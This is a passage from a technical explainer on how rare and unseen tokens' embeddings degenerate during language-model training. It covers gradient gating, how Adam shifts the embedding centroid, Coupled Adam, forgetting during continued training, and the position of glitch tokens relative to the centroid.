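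Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2020) provide more direct support in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*. They found that the condition almost always held, even without layer normalization, and that it was "nearly impossible" for two hidden states to have a dot product of zero or less. The second finding is stronger than the theorem requires, because if all the dot products are positive, the opposite of any hidden state is a suitable direction. Their models were LSTMs, which predate the transformer, with vocabularies of about 10,000 and 30,000 words.

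Even where the condition holds, the vectors in real models stay limited in length. Under plain gradient descent, each step is proportional to the token's probability, which falls roughly exponentially as the vector lengthens, so the length grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps. Adam largely removes this slowdown. Weight decay also limits the length by pulling the vector toward zero. The theorem is better read as a statement about direction. The loss keeps pushing the vectors of all never-seen tokens the same way, and this push does not fall to zero at any finite point.

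Gao and colleagues extend the argument to words that do occur, but seldom. They split the loss into a part from sentences without the word and a part from the small share $\varepsilon$ of sentences that contain it. Suppose the first part curves upwards by at least $\alpha$ in every direction, and the second has absolute value below $B$ and curvature no lower than $-\beta$. Then, if $\varepsilon$ is small enough to keep the denominator positive, the best vector for the whole loss, $u^*_\varepsilon$, lies close to the best vector for the first part alone, $u^*$:

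$$\lVert u^* - u^*_\varepsilon \rVert^2 \le \frac{4\varepsilon B}{\alpha - \varepsilon(\alpha+\beta)}$$

The sentences that lack one rare word are nearly the same as those that lack another, so the two words' best vectors should be close to each other. The requirement of a minimum curvature $\alpha$ is demanding, because the loss for a never-seen word flattens out as its vector lengthens. The loss has no minimum curvature unless the developers add a penalty on the size of the parameters. If the penalty is weak, $\alpha$ is small and the bound is useful only for extremely rare words.

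As a remedy, Gao and colleagues added the average cosine similarity between embeddings to the loss as a penalty. Zhang, Gao and colleagues showed that the optimum may still be infinitely far away. The penalty depends only on a vector's direction, so lengthening a vector that points away from all the hidden states still lowers the loss without increasing the penalty. Gao's team described the resulting embeddings as lying in a narrow cone, but later work, summarised in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026), attributes most of the effect to a common shift caused by Adam.

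### Which part of the gradient does the damage

The 2019 argument left open whether rare tokens cause the problem or are only affected by it. Yu, Song and colleagues tested this in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) by switching off parts of training. They trained a six-layer transformer on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 103 million words, and divided its vocabulary by frequency into frequent (30% of the tokens), medium (50%) and rare (20%) groups. In plots from early in training, the rare group separated from the rest first, and the other groups followed.

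They then kept the rare tokens' embeddings frozen at their initial random values. They measured the effect with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, where lower is better. They also computed an isotropy score, which is near 1 when the embeddings are spread evenly over all directions and near 0 when they are heavily concentrated in some.

| Frozen during training | Perplexity, frequent | Perplexity, medium | Perplexity, rare | Perplexity, all | Isotropy, all |
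|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.58 | 224.24 | 813.76 | 20.77 | 0.293 |
| Rare tokens' embeddings | 16.48 | 233.92 | 3,017.53 | 20.78 | 0.739 |
| Only the push from other rare answers | 16.61 | 220.07 | 645.24 | 20.76 | 0.317 |

Freezing the rare embeddings made the model much worse at predicting rare tokens. It also kept the rare group isotropic, which was almost guaranteed because random vectors point in all directions. But the frequent group's isotropy rose from 0.426 to 0.840, although its training had not changed. When Yu and colleagues froze the rare embeddings for a while and then unfroze them, the rare group's isotropy fell steeply, and the frequent group's fell after it.

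The hidden states plausibly link the vectors of rare and frequent tokens. Once many rare vectors point the same way, the model can lower all their logits together by shifting its hidden states in the opposite direction. The frequent tokens' vectors would then shift too, because the loss pulls them towards those hidden states.

To find out which part of a rare token's gradient was responsible, Yu and colleagues split it into three sums. For a rare token $r$, with $p_{r|i}$ as its probability at position $i$, the gradient is

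$$\underbrace{\sum_{\text{answer is } r} (p_{r|i}-1)\,h_i}_{\text{pull}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{\text{answer is not rare}} p_{r|i}\,h_i}_{\text{push from common answers}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{\text{answer is another rare token}} p_{r|i}\,h_i}_{\text{push from other rare answers}}$$

Yu and colleagues always kept the pull, since without it training would not move the token's vector toward the contexts where the token belongs. Freezing only the push from other rare answers changed little, as the last row of the table shows. Freezing only the push from common answers improved isotropy and cut the rare group's perplexity to almost a tenth of the 645 in that row, but the medium group's perplexity rose to 240.72. They concluded that the push from common answers is the main cause. This fits the gradient, because nearly every position in ordinary text has a common token as its answer.

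### Gradient gating

Removing that push completely would also remove the model's main evidence about where a rare token does not belong. Yu and colleagues therefore scale it down according to how rare the token is, a method they call adaptive gradient gating. They count the number of times $a_k$ that each token $k$ occurred in the last $K$ training steps, where $K$ is the number of steps in one pass through the data. They treat the token as rare if $a_k/K$ is below a threshold, which they chose between 0.01 and 0.05.

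When the answer at a position is a common token, the method multiplies the push on each rare token by $a_k/K$. A token that occurred five times in 1,000 steps gets 0.5% of its usual push, and a token that never occurred gets none. When the answer is a rare token, the factor is $a_k$ divided by the average count of the rare tokens, capped at 1, so only rare tokens with below-average counts get a weaker push. The method doesn't change the pull or the gradient that flows back into the hidden states, so the rest of the network learns from the ordinary loss.

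In the five-token example, gating would leave the unseen tokens C, D and E at the origin, while A and B would move as before. The moves cancel under plain gradient descent, but with gating they would not, and the centroid would shift by (0.24, 0).

Yu and colleagues tested the method on a model with the architecture of GPT-2 medium, which they trained from scratch on WikiText-103.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With gating |
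|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, frequent tokens | 13.30 | 13.35 |
| Perplexity, medium tokens | 146.47 | 146.44 |
| Perplexity, rare tokens | 438.67 | 75.39 |
| Perplexity, all tokens | 15.51 | 15.51 |
| Different rare tokens predicted | 91 | 345 |
| Isotropy score | 0.377 | 0.813 |

The large drop in rare-token perplexity does not by itself show that the model predicts more accurately where rare tokens belong. This perplexity is measured only at positions where a rare token is the correct answer, so a method that raises the probability of rare tokens everywhere will lower it. For the same reason, it isn't clear that predicting 345 different rare tokens is an improvement, when the human-written text contained 300.

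Tests of word similarity, which compare the cosine similarities between embeddings with human ratings of how alike two words are, avoid this problem. Gating raised the rank correlation (multiplied by 100) from 33.6 to 55.1 on one set of word pairs and from 35.5 to 65.5 on another. The smallest gain, from 32.1 to 36.4, was on the set made up of rare words. Gating therefore seems to improve the arrangement of the whole vocabulary more than the meaning captured by the embeddings of rare tokens, which still appear in few training examples. In English–German translation, gating raised a standard transformer's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 27.30 to 28.70, compared with 28.38 for the cosine penalty from 2019.

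Yu and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Isotropy was 0.367 without the gate for common answers, slightly below ordinary training, and 0.701 without the gate for rare answers. This agrees with the freezing experiments that the push from common answers matters more, but suggests that the push from other rare answers also has some effect on the rarest tokens.

These experiments started from random embeddings, and pretrained models behave differently. Zhang, Li and Okumura (2024), in *Reconsidering Degeneration of Token Embeddings with Definitions for Encoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned two older models, BART and RoBERTa. Tokens present in the fine-tuning data and tokens absent from it drifted into different regions, but the embeddings as a whole did not collapse as they had in Yu's model.

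The push can still do harm at that stage. Han and colleagues tried a blunter form of gating while training models further on Korean: they changed a token's output embedding only at steps where the token appeared in the current batch. Gating reduced forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on the older kinds of text, by between 38% and 70% in five models. It did not reduce forgetting in a sixth, Pythia-160M, whose training had become unstable. Without gating, the one-sided push damaged the output embeddings of absent tokens, which had been useful before the Korean training began.

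### Input embeddings

In an untied model, an input embedding gets a gradient only when the model reads its token. That gradient comes back through all the layers from the predictions at that position and later ones. It has no fixed direction comparable to the push away from the mean hidden state.

Han and colleagues trained five models with untied embeddings on 40 million tokens of Korean. Between 35% and 51% of the numbers in the input embedding matrices received no gradient during this training, while every number in the output matrices received one. The input figure was 36.6% for all three Pythia models, which have 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The tokenizer and the training text determine which input rows receive a gradient, and these were the same for all three models.

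The push also moves the token's input embedding in a tied model, because tied models use the same vector for input and output. If the model in the five-token example were tied, C, D and E would have identical input embeddings, and the model could not distinguish them as inputs. In a real tied model, the vectors start from different random values, so some difference remains, but it carries no information about what the tokens mean.

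## How the optimizer enlarges that push

Adam and AdamW (Adam with a separate weight-decay term) rescale every gradient before applying it. This cancels most of the slowdown that limits an unseen token's movement under plain gradient descent. It also upsets the balance between the movements of rare and common tokens that would otherwise keep the centroid in place.

### Adam's update

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed an optimizer that keeps two running averages for every number in the model. One averages the recent gradients $g_t$, and the other, the second-moment estimate, averages their squares:

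$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam divides them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$. With hats for the corrected values, the update of a parameter $\theta$ is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba recommend $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. Most of the language-model experiments below use $\beta_2 = 0.95$, so the second-moment estimate reflects roughly the last 20 steps instead of the last 1,000.

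The update divides the average gradient by the typical size of a gradient, so the gradient's scale cancels. A parameter whose gradient is $10^{-6}$ at every step has $\hat m = \sqrt{\hat v} = 10^{-6}$ and moves by about $0.99\,\eta$ per step, while one whose gradient is always 1 moves by $\eta$. If the gradient alternates between 1 and −1, $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is still 1, but the positive and negative gradients nearly cancel in $\hat m$, and the steps shrink to about $0.05\,\eta$.

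Kingma and Ba intended this. They call $\hat m/\sqrt{\hat v}$ a signal-to-noise ratio and argue that steps should be small when the right direction is unclear. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) interprets the ratio similarly, treating Adam's running averages as estimates of the gradient's mean and variance. A steady gradient usually justifies a full step, but the gradient on an absent token's output vector is steady only because the text never contains the token, and it stays steady long after the token's probability has become negligible.

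Han and colleagues measured how far parameters moved during 120 steps of further training on Korean text. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the parameters with the smallest gradients ($\sqrt{\hat v}$ below $10^{-6}$) moved about twice as far as those with gradients at least 100 times larger. Almost all of these small-gradient parameters are in the embedding matrix. They also moved in straighter lines, with a net displacement of 90% of the distance travelled, against 43% for the parameters with the largest gradients. In Pythia-1.4B, the small-gradient parameters moved two thirds as far as the others, which is still far for parameters with such small gradients.

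### The five tokens under Adam

In Adam's first step, $\hat m$ equals the gradient and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ equals its absolute value. Every coordinate with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by the learning rate, ignoring $\epsilon$. For the five tokens and two contexts of the earlier example, the moves are:

| Token | Plain gradient descent, step size 1 | Adam, learning rate $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.2) | ($\eta$, $\eta$) |
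| B | (0.6, −0.2) | ($\eta$, −$\eta$) |
| C, D and E, each | (−0.4, 0) | (−$\eta$, 0) |
| Sum over all five | (0, 0) | (−$\eta$, 0) |

The moves no longer sum to zero, and the centroid shifts by $-\eta/5$ in the first coordinate. All the moves along that coordinate are now the same size, so the centroid moves in the direction that more tokens take. If the vocabulary had 1,000 tokens and only A and B occurred, the centroid would move by $0.996\,\eta$, almost as far as each absent token. Real batches are closer to the 1,000-token case, since most tokens in a large vocabulary appear rarely or not at all in any one batch.

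Adam's later steps also stay large. Suppose an unseen token's gradient falls from 0.4 to 0.24 between the first step and the second, as it did under plain gradient descent. The second plain step is then 60% as long as the first, whereas Adam's is about 96% as long. Kar analyses an extreme version of this, sign descent, in which every step is exactly $\eta$ in the direction opposite to the gradient. Some models add a learned bias to each token's logit, and under sign descent the bias of a token that never occurs falls by $\eta$ at every step of training. Adam's steps eventually shrink because of $\epsilon$, but only once $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is no longer much larger than $10^{-8}$.

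Kar also gives an exact formula for the shift. Let $d_i$ be the factor by which the optimizer multiplies token $i$'s averaged gradient $m_i$ in some coordinate. The centroid's change in that coordinate is

$$\Delta\bar u = -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_i(d_i,\, m_i)$$

where the covariance runs over the vocabulary. It is zero if all tokens have the same factor. In the first coordinate of the example, the unseen tokens have both the larger factor (1/0.4 against 1/0.6) and the positive gradients, so the covariance is positive, at 0.2, and the centroid moves in the negative direction.

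The formula covers every optimizer that scales each coordinate separately. Kar tested twelve optimizers on the softmax layer with 512 classes. Plain gradient descent, its two versions with momentum, Shampoo, Muon and Coupled Adam (described below) moved the centroid only by rounding error. Adam, RMSProp, AMSGrad, Adafactor, Lion and sign descent moved it by at least 0.36. Shampoo and Muon preserve the centroid because they transform the gradient matrix as a whole instead of rescaling each entry separately. But developers who train with Muon usually apply it only to the hidden layers and use AdamW for the output layer, so Muon doesn't prevent the shift in their models.

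### Token frequency and Coupled Adam

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk traced the common shift to a link between the second-moment estimate and token frequency. They split the expected squared gradient of a token's output vector into two parts. The part from positions where the token is the answer is its frequency times the average of $(1-p_i)^2$ at those positions, and they found that this average does not depend on frequency. The part from all other positions is roughly the average of $p_i^2$, which they found to be proportional to frequency. They assume that the squared hidden state, which also appears in both parts, is the same for all tokens. The whole estimate should therefore be proportional to frequency, and direct measurements during training roughly agreed, with a straight line explaining 85% of the variation on average.

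Adam divides each parameter's update by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. If one token is 10,000 times rarer than another, Adam multiplies its gradients by a factor about 100 times larger. Kingma and Ba considered this kind of adjustment an advantage, because otherwise a model learns rare features slowly. In the output layer, though, the same adjustment amplifies the push on a rare token as well as the pull.

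Coupled Adam gives every token the same scaling factor in each coordinate. It does this, for the embedding matrix only, by replacing each token's second-moment estimate with the average over the whole vocabulary. The tokens' moves then sum to zero again, and their overall size stays close to what it would be under Adam.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained pairs of models with tied embeddings, one with standard Adam and the other with Coupled Adam. The table shows a selection of the results, with standard Adam to the left of each arrow and Coupled Adam to the right. The centroid's length is given as a fraction of the average embedding's length, and word similarity is again the correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100.

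| Parameters | Training tokens | Test loss | Centroid length | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 20 billion | 3.03 → 2.97 | 0.82 → 0.03 | 5 → 57 |
| 760 million | 20 billion | 2.68 → 2.65 | 0.73 → 0.01 | 3 → 58 |
| 1.3 billion | 26 billion | 2.433 → 2.448 | 0.45 → 0.03 | 53 → 66 |
| 1.3 billion | 105 billion | 2.278 → 2.277 | 0.43 → 0.09 | 52 → 67 |
| 2.6 billion | 52 billion | 2.257 → 2.273 | 0.40 → 0.06 | 55 → 66 |
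| 2.6 billion | 210 billion | 2.131 → 2.129 | 0.41 → 0.14 | 54 → 67 |

The effect on the embeddings is large and consistent, so the second-moment estimate is clearly the main cause of the shift in these models. With standard Adam, rare tokens tended to have longer vectors than frequent ones, but with Coupled Adam they had shorter ones.

The benefit for prediction is much less certain. In the two larger models, Coupled Adam raised the loss slightly when the amount of training data was near compute-optimal, and lowered it by 0.001 or 0.002 with four times as much data. Each result comes from a single pair of runs, so the gains could be noise. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk attribute the worse results to larger batches, which left fewer training steps for the same amount of data.

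A small shift remained under Coupled Adam and grew with model size and the amount of training data. The suspected cause is weight tying. In a tied model, each embedding also receives gradients from its use as input, and these need not sum to zero.

Plain gradient descent with momentum would also preserve the centroid, but it needs its own learning rate. For the embeddings of a model with 125 million parameters, the best setting was 300 to 400 times the ordinary rate. With that setting and 20 billion training tokens, the loss was 3.00, compared with 3.03 for standard Adam and 2.97 for Coupled Adam.

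### When the common shift matters

A shift of the centroid does not by itself change a model's predictions. If training adds the same vector $\mu$ to every output embedding, every logit at a given position changes by $\mu \cdot h$, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The gradient with respect to the hidden state is also unchanged, because the extra term is $\mu$ times the sum of the factors $p_i - 1[i=y]$, which is zero. With an untied output layer, no weight decay and exact arithmetic, the shift would therefore affect neither the predictions nor the training of any other parameters.

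In a tied model, the shift also changes the input to the first layer. It also affects weight decay and some additional loss terms. The remaining exception is rounding. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* gives the example of eleven tokens, one with a logit of 128.5 and the others with 128. The first token should have a probability of 0.142. Between 128 and 256, bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, can represent only whole numbers, so 128.5 would round to 128 and the probability would become 0.091. Subtracting the mean logit first gives 0.45 and −0.05, which the format represents well enough.

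The same work proposes two ways to keep the centroid at the origin. $\mu$-centring subtracts the mean from all output embeddings after each training step, and $\mu$-loss adds a small multiple of the centroid's squared length to the loss. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg tested both methods on models with 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates. They included some very high rates because these produce instabilities in small models that otherwise appear in large ones. The table gives the largest model's learning-rate sensitivity, which is the average gap between its final loss at each of the seven rates and its best final loss.

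| Method | Untied | Tied |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.412 | 0.330 |
| Weight decay | 0.253 | 0.356 |
| z-loss (a penalty on the logarithm of the softmax denominator) | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| Soft-capping (a function that confines logits to a fixed range) | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| $\mu$-loss | 0.056 | 0.058 |
| $\mu$-centring | 0.061 | 0.066 |

The last three methods are about equally good, since small differences here are partly chance. Centring adds less than 1% to training time and, unlike soft-capping, leaves the finished model's architecture unchanged. The result also helps to establish the cause, because $\mu$-centring prevented most of the damage even though, in an untied model, it can affect the training of the other parameters only through rounding.

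Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, tested the rounding explanation by changing the precision of the output layer. They trained 28-million-parameter models at a high learning rate for about 28 times the compute-optimal number of tokens. The run with the output layer entirely in bfloat16 failed first, and a run in mixed precision failed later. In both, rounding error rose by orders of magnitude before the loss did. A third run computed the output layer in 32-bit numbers and stayed stable, although its logits also grew. When they trained the output layer with momentum gradient descent instead of AdamW, neither the logits nor the rounding error grew much, and the mixed-precision run no longer failed.

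### Probabilities below the true frequency

Centring cannot correct an error that affects rare tokens individually. Kar shows that Adam's rescaling also changes the probability at which a rare token's logit settles. Adam's second-moment estimate for the token is largest just after the token occurs, so Adam shrinks the upward step. The estimate then decays until the token occurs again, so Adam divides the small downward steps by smaller and smaller numbers.

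The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose a token occurs once every $N$ steps in batches of $B$ tokens, so its frequency is $q = 1/(NB)$, and let $p$ be the probability that the model gives it. The gradient of its bias is about $-1/B$ when the token occurs and $p$ at every other step. If the occurrence dominates the second-moment estimate, then $n$ steps later the square root of the estimate has shrunk by a factor of $\beta_2^{n/2}$. The logit stops drifting when one upward step balances all the downward steps in a gap:

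$$\frac{1}{B} = p \sum_{n=1}^{N-1} \beta_2^{-n/2} \approx p\,\frac{2\,(e^{k/2}-1)}{1-\beta_2}, \qquad k = N(1-\beta_2) = \frac{1-\beta_2}{qB}$$

Dividing both sides by $N$ turns the left side into $q$ and gives

$$\frac{p}{q} = \frac{k}{2\,(e^{k/2}-1)}$$

$k$ is the gap between occurrences divided by the memory of the second-moment estimate, which is $1/(1-\beta_2)$ steps. The ratio is close to 1 when $k$ is small and falls quickly once $k$ exceeds 1. The learning rate does not affect the ratio because it scales the upward and downward steps equally.

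With $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and batches of 4,096 tokens, a token that makes up 1.2 in 100,000 of the text occurs about once every 20 steps, which is also the length of the memory. So $k$ is about 1, and the model gives the token a probability of about 0.77 times its true frequency. For a token ten times rarer, $k$ is about 10 and the ratio is about 0.03. The model would predict this token about once in 26 million positions, although it occurs once in 830,000.

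Kar's formula assumes that the token arrives at regular intervals, treats the logit as a single learned number, and sets $\beta_1$ and $\epsilon$ to zero. In simulations, adding momentum made little difference, but random arrivals made a large one. The total downward push grows faster than the length of a gap, so the extra push from a few unusually long gaps exceeds the reduction from many short ones. The formula remained roughly right for $k$ below 1. Near $k = 5$, tokens in a simulated vocabulary with random arrivals received about 0.03 of their true frequency, while the formula predicts 0.22.

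Kar then trained a small language model on data from a known random process, so the correct probabilities were known. Half of the model's 4,096 vocabulary entries never occurred in the data. The second column below gives the typical ratio of learned probability to training-data frequency for tokens expected to appear less than once in 20 batches. The third gives the model's distance from the true distribution (KL divergence, where 0 is perfect), and the last gives the average logit over the vocabulary.

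| Optimizer | Learned probability ÷ frequency, rare tokens | Distance from the true distribution | Mean logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.80 | 0.094 | 0.0 |
| Adam, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | 0.07 | 0.228 | −46.8 |
| Adam, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ | 0.94 | 0.159 | −8.5 |
| AMSGrad, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | 0.87 | 0.124 | −5.3 |
| Coupled Adam, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | 0.84 | 0.124 | 0.0 |

Gradient descent has no such bias in theory, so its ratio of 0.80 probably reflects unfinished training, and ratios between 0.8 and 1 aren't evidence of bias. AMSGrad, a variant of Adam whose second-moment estimate never decreases, shifted the mean logit but treated rare tokens almost correctly, so the two problems are distinct. The distances are harder to interpret because Adam with $\beta_2 = 0.999$ had no visible bias but still fitted the data worse than AMSGrad, so something besides rare tokens must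 contribute to them.

Kar leaves open whether the bias is measurable in large language models. Their training batches often contain millions of tokens. With four million tokens per batch and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, $k$ exceeds 1 only for tokens that occur less than once in 80 million. Fine-tuning uses much smaller batches, so the bias could affect a substantial part of the vocabulary there.

### Forgetting through unseen tokens

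When a model is trained further, many tokens that were common in the old data may be missing from the new data. Han and colleagues trained three models on Korean and found that the output vectors of absent tokens moved 2.5 to 4 times as far as those of tokens that were the correct next token at least 1,000 times. Unlike a shift shared by all output vectors, this changes the logits of some tokens relative to others, and therefore the model's predictions.

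Han and colleagues tested how much this movement contributes to forgetting. They divided each model's parameters into input embeddings, output embeddings and everything else, and split each part by the size of $\sqrt{\hat v}$. They then repeated the training, freezing one group at its original values each time, and measured how much less the model forgot.

Freezing the output parameters with $\sqrt{\hat v}$ below $10^{-6}$ removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five models, and the models still learned Korean at least as well. These parameters made up roughly three quarters or more of each output matrix. Freezing the corresponding input parameters changed forgetting by less than 2% in the four untied models. Freezing an equal number of parameters in the rest of the network removed between 0.4% and 12%, so the number of frozen parameters does not explain the result. The experiment selected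 parameters by gradient size, not by token, but freezing the output vectors of all tokens that occurred fewer than 1,000 times in the new text had a similar effect.

These percentages don't add up to a fixed total. Freezing parameters elsewhere in the network that had larger gradients sometimes prevented even more of the forgetting, up to 57%, but it also prevented up to 41% of the new learning. The output vectors of scarce tokens are unusual because freezing them prevents almost none of the new learning.

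As a remedy, Han and colleagues propose raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$ for the output matrix only. In Adam, $\epsilon$ scales each step by $\sqrt{\hat v}/(\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon)$. For a typical output parameter, $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is between $10^{-8}$ and $8 \times 10^{-8}$, so the larger $\epsilon$ cuts the step to less than a thousandth of its size. The step shrinks much less for parameters with large gradients, which belong mostly to tokens that do occur.

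| Model | Rise in loss on old text | Removed by freezing | Removed by raising $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.664 | 31% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.629 | 51% | 68% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.361 | 37% | 48% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.473 | 34% | 45% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1.137 | 31% | 39% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.109 | – | 60% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.101 | – | 65% |

None of the seven models learned less Korean on average in these runs. The result is also good evidence for Adam's role, because raising $\epsilon$ changes only Adam's rescaling.

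The remedy failed in several settings:

- At the learning rate where Pythia-160M learned most, its training collapsed, and raising $\epsilon$ made forgetting 22% worse. At a tenth of that rate, it removed 73%.
- At a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, it removed between 2% and 31% across eight models, and at such rates several of them also failed to learn the new text properly.
- Results for Pythia-410M varied widely. Over six runs with different random seeds, it removed between 5% and 47% of the forgetting, and two of the runs also lost much of the new learning.
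- On Alpaca, a set of English instructions with few unfamiliar tokens, it removed only 6% to 15%. On a Korean version of the same kind of data, it removed 30% to 43%.

The explanation predicts the Alpaca result, since fewer tokens are missing from English text. Han and colleagues could roughly rank new datasets in advance by how much forgetting they would cause, using the share of positions in the old text whose correct next token is scarce in the new text. For Pythia-410M, this share was 34% for mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean, and forgetting rose in the same order. The Korean run used a higher learning rate, which exaggerates its forgetting relative to the other two. The share predicted forgetting poorly when comparing different models.

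Repairing the vectors after training hardly worked. Han and colleagues subtracted some or all of the absent tokens' shared movement and recovered less than 5% of the loss. Removing all of it damaged the newly learned Korean, because it restored probability to tokens that do not occur in Korean text. When they kept the shared movement and removed the rest of each vector's change, forgetting grew by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4. The rest of the change had apparently compensated in part for the shared movement, so removing one without the other does more harm than good.

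## Where rare tokens lie in trained models

Some studies find that rare tokens have vectors close to zero, and others find that their vectors are among the longest in the matrix. Both can be right, because a vector's length depends on which matrix is measured, how the developers applied weight decay, and whether the token is rare or completely absent from the training text.

### Unread input vectors

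In an untied model, the input embedding of a token that the model never reads gets no gradient, so only its starting value and weight decay matter. AdamW's weight decay multiplies a parameter by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay coefficient. After $T$ steps, the remaining fraction of the vector's length is

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^T \approx e^{-\eta\lambda T}$$

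With a learning rate of 0.0003, a decay of 0.1 and 100,000 steps, the exponent is −3, so the vector keeps about 5% of its length and its direction does not change. Most developers lower the learning rate during training, which weakens the decay. If the rate falls steadily from 0.0003 to zero, its average is half as large and 22% of the length remains. The vector of a token that appears once every 100 steps shrinks by at most 0.3% between appearances, so this shrinkage matters mainly for tokens that almost never appear in training.

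Developers apply the decay in different ways. Land and Bartolo found three different rules among models that use the GPT-NeoX tokenizer.

| Models | Input embeddings that decay at each step | Length for an unread token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX, Pythia | Only those the model reads at that step | Low, but not near zero |
| OLMo v1 | None | Not near zero |
| OLMo v1.7 | All | Near zero |

Under the GPT-NeoX rule, the input embedding of a token that never occurs in training does not decay, so in both GPT-NeoX and OLMo v1 it keeps its initial length. That length is short enough to distinguish under-trained tokens in GPT-NeoX and Pythia, but not in OLMo v1, presumably because trained tokens there have similar lengths. Land and Bartolo therefore had to rely on the output embeddings for OLMo v1.

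Padding rows show what happens to a vector that the model never reads. Developers often make the embedding matrix slightly larger than the vocabulary, and Qwen3.8-27B has 243 extra rows that belong to no token. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* that these rows have a median length of 0.228, compared with 0.93 for ordinary tokens. The 99th percentile of their lengths is only 0.233, as expected for random vectors with 5,120 independent coordinates, whose lengths vary by about 1%. The rows therefore look like their random starting values, possibly all shrunk by the same factor.

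How short unread vectors are varies by model. The median unread vector is 24% as long as a typical trained one in Qwen3.8-27B and about 1% as long in MiniMax-M3.1-Flash. In MiniCPM5-2B, the input embeddings of the 478 reserved tokens are exactly zero.

### Output vectors and tied matrices

The output embeddings of unseen tokens receive nearly the same gradient updates, so they point in nearly the same direction. Land and Bartolo suggest that the model learns a constant vector that appears in both its hidden states and these embeddings. The dot product of a hidden state and an unseen token's embedding then gives that token a very low logit in every context.

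A simple model shows how weight decay affects the similarity between unseen tokens. Treat each output embedding as the sum of a random starting vector of length $r$ and a displacement of length $c$ that all unseen tokens share. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the random parts are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the displacement, so the cosine similarity between two unseen tokens is about

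$$\frac{c^2}{c^2+r^2}$$

If the shared and random parts both have length 1, the similarity is 0.5. If weight decay then shrinks the random part to 5% of its length while the push keeps the shared part at length 1, the similarity rises to 0.998. Weight decay can make the vectors of unseen tokens almost identical without making them short.

In MiniCPM5-2B, an extreme case, all 478 reserved tokens have exactly the same output embedding, with a length of 0.385. Training from different random values would be unlikely to produce exact equality, so the developers probably set these embeddings to the same value at some point.

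In a tied model, the push and the decay act on the same vector, and the decay can't bring it to zero while the push continues. A length near zero is therefore not a reliable sign of an unread token in GPT-2 or Gemma.

### Distances from the centroid

Rumbelow and Watkins turned to the glitch tokens' distance from the centroid after their first guess, that these tokens had the shortest vectors in the matrix, proved wrong. Their follow-up post lists the tokens nearest to and farthest from the centroid in three models, and " TheNitrome" appears in a list for each.

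| Model | Mean distance, all tokens | " TheNitrome" | Among the nearest | Among the farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (tied) | 3.39 | 1.54 | " externalToEVA" (1.53), "quickShip" (1.53), control characters | "SPONSORED" (5.57), "soDeliveryDate" (5.41), "enegger" (5.41) |
| GPT-2 XL (tied) | 1.84 | 3.32 | "'re" (1.10), " It" (1.11), " That" (1.13) | "rawdownload" (3.34), "embedreportprint" (3.33), control characters |
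| GPT-J (untied) | 1.00 | 0.06 | " attRot" (0.06), " SolidGoldMagikarp" (0.06), " Adinida" (0.06) | "gif" (1.23), "kids" (1.20), "cheat" (1.19) |

Glitch tokens lie near the centroid only in GPT-J, where " TheNitrome" is at 6% of the mean token distance from it. In GPT-2 small, the same token is at 45%, which is closer than average but not near the centroid. In GPT-2 XL it is at 181%, and the tokens nearest the centroid are common words.

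GPT-2 small also has glitch tokens at the other extreme. Its 20 farthest tokens include "soDeliveryDate", "inventoryQuantity" and "isSpecialOrderable", which all come from the code behind an online shop. Many of the others are word endings such as "enegger", "theless" and "terday", which nearly always follow the same one or two tokens. The shop tokens probably occur in equally fixed sequences. Each time such a token occurs, the loss pulls its vector strongly towards one specific kind of hidden state. By contrast, " TheNitrome" never occurs in OpenWebText, according to a comment on Rumbelow and Watkins's first post, so the loss has probably only pushed its vector away from hidden states. Rare and absent tokens can therefore lie on opposite sides of the average, even within one model.

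This does not explain GPT-2 XL, where the tokens that seem absent from the training data are farthest from the centroid. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that anomalous tokens stay near their starting values, which differed between models. That can only be part of the explanation for GPT-2, because its input and output embeddings are tied and the loss changes even an absent token's vector at every step. They also proposed that tokens near the centroid are harder to repeat, because GPT-2 XL had repeated more of the anomalous tokens than the other two models, but a comparison of three models that also differ in size and training can't establish this.

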